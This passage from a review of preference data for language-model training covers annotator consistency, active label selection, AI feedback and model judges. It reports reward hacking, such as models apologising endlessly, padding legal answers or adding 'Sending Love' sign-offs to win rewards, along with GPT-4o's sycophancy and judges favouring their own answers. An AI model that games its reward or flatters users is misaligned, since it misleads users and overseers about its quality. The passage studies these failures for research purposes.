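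In the second dataset, PluriHarms, nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers compared each person's scores for requests that asked for the same thing in different words. Across three such pairs, about one person in six gave the two wordings scores more than 30 points apart. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

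Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the harm judgements a developer would get. They grouped the requests by theme and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in a random selection of that person's ratings. People with high ratios counted as inconsistent. They simulated small annotation projects by drawing five people for each request and recording whether most of them rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm judgement for 18.6% of requests and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points.

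Both figures probably overstate the effect of filtering. The paper's appendix counts 17 flipped verdicts when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half votes. These add up to 28 of the 150 requests, or 18.7%, so the reported figure seems to combine two separate comparisons. Filtering out the less consistent half would flip only 17 verdicts, or about 11%. The 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves, and dropping one of them moves the overall average by only about half that. PluriHarms also consists mostly of borderline requests, where a small shift can flip a majority.

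The filter removes a point of view along with noise, because the people it removes rate requests as less harmful on average. If it removed only noise, even 11% would be a good reason to filter. The measure of inconsistency makes the bias worse, because it is based on how much a person's ratings vary within one theme. Someone who gives 5 to a harmless question about child safety and 95 to a request for help with grooming is judging well, but varies much more than someone who gives 90 to anything that mentions children. The filter may therefore favour people who react to the topic over those who judge the specific request.

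Filters for careless workers have a similar weakness. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) finds that most spammers' labels look much like those of good annotators, and that most methods narrow the range of opinion as they remove more people, without getting better at catching spammers. *NUTMEG* (2025) partly addresses this with a method that estimates annotators' reliability while allowing different groups to hold different views.

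A safer check is to compare people with themselves on identical items, because someone who scores the same greeting at 10 and 100 gives no usable information, whatever their opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, which they estimate would add about $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. They leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered data would be any better. Both of their datasets consist of ratings, and in PluriHarms people rated requests instead of answers, so neither dataset shows how often people reverse themselves when choosing between two answers.

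### Training too hard against a learned reward

A reward model can predict annotators' choices well and still lead training astray. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a model that has three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | How often the model gives it at first | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
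| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The learned reward correctly puts the good answer above the mediocre one, and these two make up 98% of what the model writes. It overrates only the rare bad answer, which has some irrelevant feature that the reward model has come to value. A lower β means harder training. The same multiplication by exp(r/β) gives the averages after training:

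| Training | Share of bad answers | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| β = 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| β = 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| β = 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| β = 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |

Moderate training helps because it replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Once the mediocre answers are gone, the model can earn more reward only by giving the bad answer more often, which is called reward over-optimisation. The learned reward rises throughout, so a developer watching only that number would see steady progress even after the model's answers start to get worse.

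More comparisons of the starting model's answers would rarely expose the fault, because only about 4% of randomly drawn pairs would include the bad answer. This is another reason to collect comparisons of the current model's answers.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the standard study of what happens when models are trained against an imperfect reward model. They used a stronger reward model to stand in for true quality. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), quality by the stronger measure eventually fell, both with reinforcement learning and when they generated many answers and kept the one the imperfect model scored highest. The gap between the two scores grew predictably with the strength of the optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slowed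 the process, but each round helped less than the one before.

More recent experiments show the same pattern with rubrics. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, with a cheap language model grading its answers against written criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger model that cost 20 times as much graded the answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from about 68% to 46%. The stronger judge is also a model and could misjudge the answers, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises.

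Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by randomly ignoring 30–50% of the criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the model to rely on one trick. On the science questions, this only shrank the decline from about 22 points to between 16 and 18.

Language models can use crude tricks to raise their reward. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to favour apologies, and the language model apologised so persistently that training collapsed. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose training reward rose while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

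An imperfect reward doesn't always harm training. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting answers by its scores does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour answers that training can easily produce more of, such as long, apologetic or flattering ones.

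### Feedback from ordinary users

Chatbot users give feedback for free when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down or choose an emoji. They are also the people the product is for, whereas paid annotators can only guess what users want. Their feedback would do much to relieve the shortage of labels, but that shortage is only part of the problem.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made user feedback an additional reward in training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Users who asked whether to stop taking a medicine or quit a job could no longer rely on it to disagree.

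In OpenAI's tests before release, the update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

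OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call". It believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

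The test on users had the same weakness as the new reward, because both measured whether people liked an answer at the time. Running the test on ten times as many users would have given the same result with more confidence. The expert testers, a much smaller group, noticed something that did not show up in the test results.

OpenAI altered several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the episode doesn't prove that the thumbs caused the change. An experiment at Meta gives cleaner evidence. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted "Love" reactions, a heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, but a popular product handles enough messages that the team could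 still build a training set of a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts.

With the heaviest weight, users gave 28% more Love reactions, but the model's helpfulness and safety scores fell. The model also learned to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart when saying goodbye. A lighter weight led to 9.7% more Love reactions, with a smaller drop in helpfulness.

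The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with users' actual reactions. The main problem, more than noise, was that hearts are only loosely related to whether an answer is correct or safe. For its social chatbots, Meta later used comparisons by trained annotators as the main reward, and used predicted thumbs-ups only to help select training examples.

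## Getting more from each human label

Many of the comparisons developers pay for change the reward model very little, because it could already predict the annotator's choice. Each label adjusts the model in proportion to the probability it had given to the response the annotator rejected. If the model correctly gives one response a 95% chance of being chosen, the adjustment is usually 0.05 and occasionally 0.95, averaging 0.095. If it gives each response a 50% chance, the adjustment is always 0.5, about five times as much. Developers may therefore get more from a fixed budget by having people judge only the pairs whose labels would change the model most, a practice known as active selection.

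A good method for selecting pairs to label has to distinguish between two reasons why a reward model's prediction may be near 50%. People may be evenly split, in which case one more answer is mostly noise, or the model may have had no relevant training, in which case one answer would be very informative. Selecting pairs only by how close their predictions are to 50% would waste labels on the first kind.

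### A tenfold saving in simulation

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built such a method. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained on example answers. Their method takes prompts in batches of 64 and updates both the reward model and the language model after every batch.

The language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. To choose one pair for a person to judge, the reward model uses 100 small additional networks, which start from different random settings and train on the same labels. Their predictions tend to agree on pairs like those already judged and differ on unfamiliar ones, so the method selects the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. If all 100 networks give the first answer a 50% chance of being preferred, the variance is zero and the pair is a known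 toss-up. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16.

In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", which are different answers, so a judge's choice between them is informative.

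The method then updates the reward model with the judge's choices and uses the reward model to train the language model. Training makes each answer in a pair more or less likely according to p − ½, where p is the predicted chance that it beats the other. If p is 0.6 for one answer, that answer gets a weight of +0.1 and the other gets −0.1. The language model also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 answers, and on another 64 prompts without new labels, so each judgement affects much more than the pair it was about.

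Earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every push. A nudge of 0.02 changes pushes of +0.10 and −0.10 to +0.12 and −0.08. They show that the nudge works but don't explain why. One possible reason is that pushing an answer down makes all other text more likely, including nonsense, while pushing an answer up favours text the model already writes.

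The method used fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Offline RLHF here means collecting every comparison on the starting model's answers, then training the reward model and the language model once.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices would match a billion under offline RLHF, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation. They had only 200,000 training prompts, so they could not measure offline RLHF beyond that point. They instead fitted a curve to each method's win rate, the chance that its answer beats the starting model's:

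win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.5, the gain at a million would be only about 70. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every time, which neither may do.

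In all of these experiments, a simulator chose between the answers instead of people. The simulator was a reward model based on Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It converts its scores into probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula and then samples a choice, so its choices are somewhat random. But it applies a single set of preferences, without fatigue or delay. Real annotators disagree with each other and may be guessing on the pairs that the method rates as most informative.

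The same simulator scored the finished models, so exploiting its quirks would count as improvement. A method that learns a judge's preferences ten times faster may also learn the judge's faults faster. The experiment is good evidence that active selection and frequent updates save labels when the judge is consistent, but it doesn't show how much of that saving would remain with human judges.

The tenfold gain over offline RLHF probably also overstates the saving for developers such as Meta, which already collect fresh comparisons as their models improve. Asghari and colleagues measured that gain at 20,000 choices. They also tested a version of RLHF that retrained after every 25,600 choices, but it is identical to offline RLHF until its first retraining, so it could not have done better at 20,000. According to *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review of the paper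 in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, periodic retraining and frequent updates with random pairs both helped but did not close the gap.

### When selection does no better than chance

Other experiments give mixed results. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) had already found that choosing uncertain pairs greatly reduced the number of queries, though its experiments updated only the reward model. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a larger bonus for exploring kinds of comparison that past labels cover poorly. Suppose 99 past comparisons were about length and one was about accuracy. In a simple version of the formula, the bonus for another comparison about accuracy would be seven times as large as the bonus for another about length. The paper reports consistent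 gains over strong alternatives.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from actively selecting which preference pairs to label. The study used AI judges and trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. Active selection won no more often than random selection with the same number of labels, and each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took about 20 times as long.

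Active selection did prevent some failures. With one 2-billion-parameter model and two of the judges, some runs collapsed under random selection, lowering average scores on general benchmarks by about 10 to 12 points. Active selection left the scores almost unchanged. The benefit was much smaller for the stronger models.

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which differs from the one used at Google DeepMind. Their rule finds prompts for which the model's output is uncertain, then picks the pairs of answers with the largest gap between the model's own implied scores. The model already scores one answer in each of these pairs much higher, so a label may add little. Their result is therefore weak evidence against choosing pairs on which many reward predictions differ.

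The choice of rule for selecting answers to compare can matter more than whether a developer uses one. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), some established rules did worse than random selection because they picked two excellent answers, which differed too little for a model to learn from. Rules that selected pairs with a clear gap in quality did better. One rule was the best for training language models directly but worse than random for training reward models, so developers would need to test a rule on their own training recipe before relying on it.

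### Correcting a model's labels

A developer can also have a language model judge every pair and ask people to label only the pairs it probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLTHF* on two public datasets of human comparisons, one with 161,000 pairs of chatbot answers and one with 93,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries.

OpenAI's GPT-4o labels the pairs first, and a reward model trains on its labels. This reward model mostly learns the patterns that GPT-4o's labels have in common, so a label that conflicts with its predictions is more likely to be wrong. The method ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's predictions support their labels. It keeps the labels at the top of the ranking and reverses those at the very bottom without human review. People judge pairs just above the bottom. A new reward model then trains on the human labels, each repeated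 four times, and on the machine labels that seem most reliable. The whole process then starts again.

To save more labels, Xu and colleagues did this on a random quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. People supplied labels for 6% of the chatbot pairs and 7% of the summary pairs, or roughly 9,700 and 6,500 judgements. Accuracy on separate test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% for chatbot answers and from 78.8% to 88.0% for summaries. The team then trained language models on the finished labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of a model trained only on examples:

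| Source of labels | Human share | Win rate, chatbot answers | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 0% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 100% | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The team recruited no new annotators. They trained a reward model on all the human labels in an existing dataset, then reversed the labels it disagreed with, which were 25% of those for chatbot answers and 20% of those for summaries. When the method called for a human judgement, they looked it up in this altered dataset. They also measured accuracy against the altered labels.

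The simulated annotators were therefore unusually consistent, and their answers depended on a reward model that had seen every human label. The alteration alone raised the win rate for fully human-labelled chatbot data from 51.0% to 55.7%, a gain about twice RLTHF's lead over that data. The fairest comparison is with human labels on randomly chosen pairs, because both methods used the same number of altered labels. Targeting did clearly better in that comparison, at least for chatbot answers. Real annotators would probably make more mistakes on the targeted pairs, which tend to be hard, so 6–7% likely underestimates the effort needed.

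### Demonstrations or comparisons

Developers also have to decide how to split a budget between demonstrations (the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning) and comparisons. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied this in more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. With fewer than about 1,000 examples, buying only demonstrations worked best. With more, spending a larger share on comparisons usually helped. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples that were 25% demonstrations worked as well as training on 20,000 that were 75% demonstrations.

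Spending the whole budget on comparisons worked badly, especially in mathematics. A model fresh from pretraining often gives an answer without showing its working. Training on comparisons then has to change how the model writes, while the training method penalises it for moving away from its original style. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations fixed this and improved results on analytical tests such as school mathematics by 15–20%.

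In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) looked for the range of splits between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) that perform nearly as well as the best one. On most tasks, 55–75% of possible splits achieve at least 90% of the best performance.

This and the fourfold saving that Raghavendra and colleagues found can both be true, because later labels add less than early ones. A model that scores 76% is within 5% of one that scores 80%, but it might need several times as many labels to match it. A developer that pays a lot for labels should therefore be stricter about what counts as nearly as good.

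Wang and colleagues suggest using a small model to find the split. The developer trains the smallest model in the family with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% demonstrations, keeps the splits that perform within 5–10% of the best, and uses the midpoint of that range for the large model. If 0%, 25% and 50% all qualify, the developer uses 25%. With a 5% cutoff, the chosen split also performed within 5% of the large model's best in 94% of cases. With a 10% cutoff, the equivalent figure was 97%. An even split is riskier, and for helpfulness on Llama models it missed the 5% range 80% of the time.

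The search costs about $2 in computing for a 1-billion-parameter model, excluding labels. Testing both extremes of a 10,000-example budget takes 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons, so a developer that buys them all from people spends twice its labelling budget before choosing a split. It could use public or machine-made labels for the search, but the experiments don't show whether the best split for those would also be best for new human labels. They also cover only models of up to 14 billion parameters and, in most cases, up to 15,000 examples, far short of the more than one million comparisons collected for Llama 2.

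### Waiting for answers

Updating a model after every few labels makes training wait for people. OpenAI's team tried this with real annotators in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), using labels from Scale, and found that fresh comparisons helped. People preferred summaries from the continuously updated model to those from an offline model about 65% of the time when each was trained on 60,000 labels, although the team warned that results varied considerably between training runs.

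The team still decided to collect labels in batches in future. A bug in any part of the system stopped everything, and by the time Scale identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels. One bug reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep. Annotators kept giving sexually explicit text very low ratings, as instructed, so by morning the model was writing only sexually explicit text.

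Google DeepMind's simulator avoided these delays. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds. If enough annotators are on call to finish each round in ten minutes, the waiting totals 52 hours. At one round a day it takes more than ten months, and at the weekly pace of the deliveries in *Llama 2* it takes six years. A developer would have to use larger batches, and Asghari and colleagues do not report how much of the saving would remain. RLTHF suits a normal data contract better. Its results improved when people's labels came in several rounds instead of one, but making the batches smaller did not clearly help further, so Xu and colleagues recommend about two rounds.

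### Harder questions cost more

Active selection removes the easy questions, so the remaining ones may take longer on average or require an expert. Questions also get harder to label without selection as models improve. In later batches, Llama 2's annotators saw more pairs of answers that were close in quality and found it harder to choose between them.

The extra computing is a smaller concern. Wang and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train on one example costs at most $0.0003 for models of up to 8 billion parameters. Raghavendra and colleagues cite a price of $0.67 for a human comparison. Even if selection made the computing 20 times as expensive, it would add less than a cent to the cost of each label.

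The price of each judgement matters far more. At $0.67 each, 200,000 random comparisons cost $134,000. If active selection needs only a tenth as many, it saves money as long as each selected comparison costs less than $6.70, which buys just under five minutes of an expert's time at $85 an hour. If the expert took ten minutes per comparison, the 20,000 selected comparisons would cost about $283,000, more than twice as much as the random ones.

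## Letting AI models give feedback or help people give it

AI feedback means using a model's comparisons or scores in place of a person's. A language model can compare two answers in seconds, for a few cents or less. The rest of the training can stay the same, because a reward model can learn from a machine's choices just as it does from an annotator's. Some developers combine human and AI feedback, for instance by having people correct the machine labels most likely to be wrong.

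According to Lambert, AI feedback began as a cheap source of preference comparisons, and developers later used AI judges to test finished models and grade answers against rubrics. Many new teams now skip human comparisons altogether, which Lambert attributes partly to secrecy. As of 2026, nobody had released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so new teams have little to copy.

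### From written principles to a training signal

An influential early version came from Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a model to handle harmful requests well without any human labels of harm. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. One of them tells the judge to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Training then went as follows:

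1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The model criticises its own answer in the light of a principle drawn at random, then rewrites the answer. It repeats this until it has four rewrites.
3. A pretrained model trains on the rewritten answers, along with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.
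4. The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge model picks the one that fits a randomly drawn principle better.
5. A reward model trains on these choices, and reinforcement learning follows as in RLHF.

In step 4, the judge gives a probability for each answer, such as 70% for one and 30% for the other, and the reward model trains on those probabilities. This worked much better than rounding them to 100% and 0%. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were all close to 0% or 100%, and the team got better results by forcing them into the range from 40% to 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% preference implies a gap of 4.6 between the two rewards, while a 60% preference implies only 0.41. The limit therefore kept the reward model from learning extreme scores, which had been pushing the language model towards extreme answers.

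People still did much of the work. An AI model made the 182,831 comparisons used to train the reward model on harmlessness, but people made the 135,296 used for helpfulness. People had also written 42,496 of the harmful prompts.

Crowdworkers then compared the finished models in conversation. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the models trained with AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The AI-feedback models also hardly ever gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". With too much training, however, they became preachy or added stock phrases, such as telling people who had asked a hostile question that they were valued and cared for.

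The comparison with human feedback was not quite fair, because the human labels of harm followed an older aim. When Anthropic collected them, it asked workers for the more harmless answer, which favoured refusals. For the final tests, it told workers to prefer answers that explained the objection, and the AI labels followed this newer aim. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model judges harm better than people do. It is better evidence of a practical advantage, since a developer that changes its aim can rewrite 16 principles in an afternoon, whereas new human labels take weeks.

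### Whether AI labels train equally good models

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a more direct comparison at Google. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers trained small models from Google's PaLM 2 family on either human preference labels or labels from the largest PaLM 2 model. People then judged the results:

| Test | Human labels | AI labels |
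|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of a model trained only on examples | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of a model trained only on examples | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. Both methods taught the models to write longer summaries, which people tend to prefer. Correcting for length lowered the win rates for summaries to 61% and 59%, so the two methods were still about equal.

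The order of the answers affected the judge's choice (position bias), so the researchers asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. If a judge gives an answer 80% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the label becomes 65%.

Reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices. On helpful dialogue, for example, they matched the human label on 67.8% of pairs, compared with 76.0% for reward models trained on human labels. Yet the language models trained with the two kinds of reward model were equally good. Agreement with existing human labels therefore doesn't reliably predict how useful a judge's labels will be in training, and Lee and colleagues recommend training a model and asking people about its output.

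The researchers also tried leaving out the reward model and having the judge rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The score is the average rating, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, so 70% on 8 and 30% on 6 gives 7.4. The researchers then rescaled this score. This method avoids the problem of a reward model going out of date. People preferred summaries from a model trained this way to those from a model trained through a reward model 60% of the time, with the same small judge in both cases. On helpfulness, the judge and the model in training started out identical, and training still improved the model. Language models, like people, may be better at recognising a good answer than at writing one.

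Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents, based on OpenAI's price for GPT-4 at the time and two passes over each pair. They estimated that a human label cost 67 cents, based on Google Cloud's list price for classifying 50 words and an average of 304 words to read. Neither figure includes setting up the work or training the annotators. Both figures date from 2023, and prices for running models have changed a great deal since then. Expert annotators also cost far more than 67 cents a label.

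### How model judges compare with people

Researchers disagree about how good model judges have become, partly because they use different standards of comparison. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that, on subjective questions, well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which tested judges on summaries of computer code and descriptions of code changes, finds that such results can mislead. Researchers usually pool several people's ratings into one label and compare the judge with that label. When the people disagree with each other, the judge often seems to match or beat them by this measure.

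An experiment in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) shows how this can happen. It had 288 people compare persuasive arguments about banning single-use plastics. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini picked the same argument as the majority 72% of the time, while two people picked the same one 56% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because voting cancels out some individual quirks, which makes a majority easier to match than an individual. If two people agree 56% of the time, a typical person can agree with the majority at most about 67% of the time. The model's lead over a typical person is therefore at least 5 points but may be well short of the 16 points between the two figures.

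*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked experts to compare research reports that AI systems had written. The judgements of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched those of individual experts 68% of the time, and matched the majority of five experts on eight of ten pairs. Random guessing would match the majority on at least eight pairs about 5% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it is based on very few reports.

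Judges did worse at ranking medical AI tools. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinical specialists compared answers to questions from real practice, and three leading models then judged the same pairs under the same conditions. The models generally agreed with the specialists on which tool was best, but differed on the rest of the order. The study measures this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, it can be converted into the share of pairs of tools that the judge put in the specialists' order:

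| Judge | Average Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order as the specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 40% |

GPT-5.5 did worse than random ordering would, largely because it rated its own answers too highly. Removing the names from the answers did not prevent this. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates an AI coach for dental hygiene, cites work linking such self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge. If that is right, a judge may also favour other models whose style resembles its own.

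All three clinical judges were also overconfident, rating wins and losses as bigger than the specialists did. This matters if the scores are used as rewards, because bigger differences have a stronger effect on training.

Repeating a judgement doesn't reveal these biases. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes one study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human raters' scores. In another study, a panel of small judges from different model families matched human raters better than one large judge did. Mixing families should help with biases that differ between them, such as each family's tendency to score its own style higher, but not with biases they share.

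### Labelling hostile comments for $28

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied how AI labels for hate speech affect the systems trained on them. They collected comments from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties and used a language model to pick out the 25,974 that dealt with immigration. They wanted to train small classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect hostility towards immigrants, which is hard to tell apart from criticism of immigration policy.

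Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of the comments by judging whether each one referred to immigrants, refugees or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments using the same two questions and the guidelines written for the crowdworkers.

The human labels cost $416, or 8.3 cents per comment. GPT-5.2's labels cost $28, or about a tenth of a cent per comment, which is roughly 1/77 of the human cost per comment.

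Hakimi and colleagues set aside 1,200 of the human-labelled comments, each with labels from three to six people, for tuning and testing. The other 3,800 had one human label each and served as training data. The team trained four kinds of classifier and measured their accuracy with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to the hostile and non-hostile categories and reaches 1 when there are no errors:

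| Classifier | 3,800 human labels | GPT-5.2 labels for the same 3,800 | All 25,974 GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |

Three of the four classifiers did better with the full set of AI labels than with the human labels. The larger number of labels explains only part of this, since GPT-5.2's labels did about as well as the human ones, or better, on the same 3,800 comments. Differences in the crowdworkers' standards may also have contributed. The strictest worker marked 37% of comments as hostile and the most lenient 17.5%, so a classifier trained on one human label per comment learned from a mixture of standards, whereas GPT-5.2 was probably more consistent.

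Active selection, with people labeling only the 530 most informative comments, would have cost about $44, more than GPT-5.2's labels for the whole pool, and it produced less accurate classifiers.

The types of error were similar in number. Classifiers trained on human labels made between 1.9 and 2.7 false alarms for every hostile comment they missed. With the full set of GPT-5.2 labels, the range was 1.9 to 2.4. The difference lay in how confident the classifiers were when they were wrong:

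| Classifier | Errors made with over 90% confidence, human labels | Errors made with over 90% confidence, all GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 7.7% | 19.6% |
| ModernGBERT | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| gbert-base | 8.9% | 11.3% |
| xlm-r-base | 2.2% | 18.3% |

Websites often use a classifier to handle clear cases and send doubtful ones to a moderator. When the classifier is confident but wrong, the moderator never sees the error. A company that switched to AI labels and saw its accuracy score rise could therefore be letting more mistakes through without review.

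GPT-5.2 also marked many comments about border control as hostile to immigrants when they were complaints about politicians. In one, the commenter asked who had caused the events of 2015. The error carried over to classifiers trained on AI labels. Relative to the topic's share of the test comments, these classifiers made four to five times as many false alarms on it as expected, compared with 2.4 times for classifiers trained on human labels. The topic makes up about 1% of the test set, so leaving it out changed the overall scores by at most 0.004.

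When human labels are the standard, GPT-5.2 is marked wrong even where its label is better than the crowdworkers'. To check for this problem, an independent expert relabelled 120 of the test comments without seeing the crowdworkers' answers. The expert agreed with the crowdworkers' majority on 88% of the comments and with Qwen3.5, another model the team tested, on 76%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model had marked the comment as hostile and the expert had not, so at least for Qwen3.5, most of the extra flags look like mistakes.

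### The human work that remains

When Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for a verdict in a single step, under a looser definition, its labels matched the human majority on 77% of the test comments. With the two questions and the crowdworkers' guidelines, they matched on 84%. An earlier version of the paper used the single-step labels, and one classifier trained on them made 243 false alarms and 21 misses. In the later version, the team also used human-labelled comments to adjust how certain each classifier had to be before marking a comment as hostile. After that, even the single-step labels led to only about three or four false alarms per miss. Both the guidelines and the adjustment depended on human work, but neither required people to label the training data.

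Someone also has to decide what the labels should mean. The guidelines count a remark as hostile only if it refers to immigrants or immigration, so a comment attacking Muslims without mentioning immigration may not count. GPT-5.2 marked 63% of the 38 comments on Islam as hostile, close to the human figure of 66%, but a developer that compared only these totals would have missed how often the model and people disagreed. They agreed on only half of the comments, slightly less than if both had flagged comments at random at those rates.

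Checking the judge can cost more than the judge's labels. The 1,200 test comments took 4,350 individual judgements, while the 3,800 training comments took one each. If every judgement cost the same, about $220 of the $416 went on the test set. Replacing the human training labels with GPT-5.2's, and paying about $6 to filter the comments, would have cut the total to about $255. That saves almost 40%, far less than the saving per label. The saving grows with the amount of training data, because the test set can stay the same size.

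A test set that is large enough overall may be too small to expose an error on one topic. With 1,200 comments, an agreement rate of 84% is accurate to within about 2 points either way. Only 11 of the test comments are about border control, so the uncertainty on that topic would be about 30 points. A team sampling at random would have to label about 10,000 comments, at a cost of $830, to find 100 on border control. If it first uses a keyword search or a model to find comments on the topic, labelling 100 of them costs about $8. The team therefore has to think beforehand about which topics the judge might get wrong.

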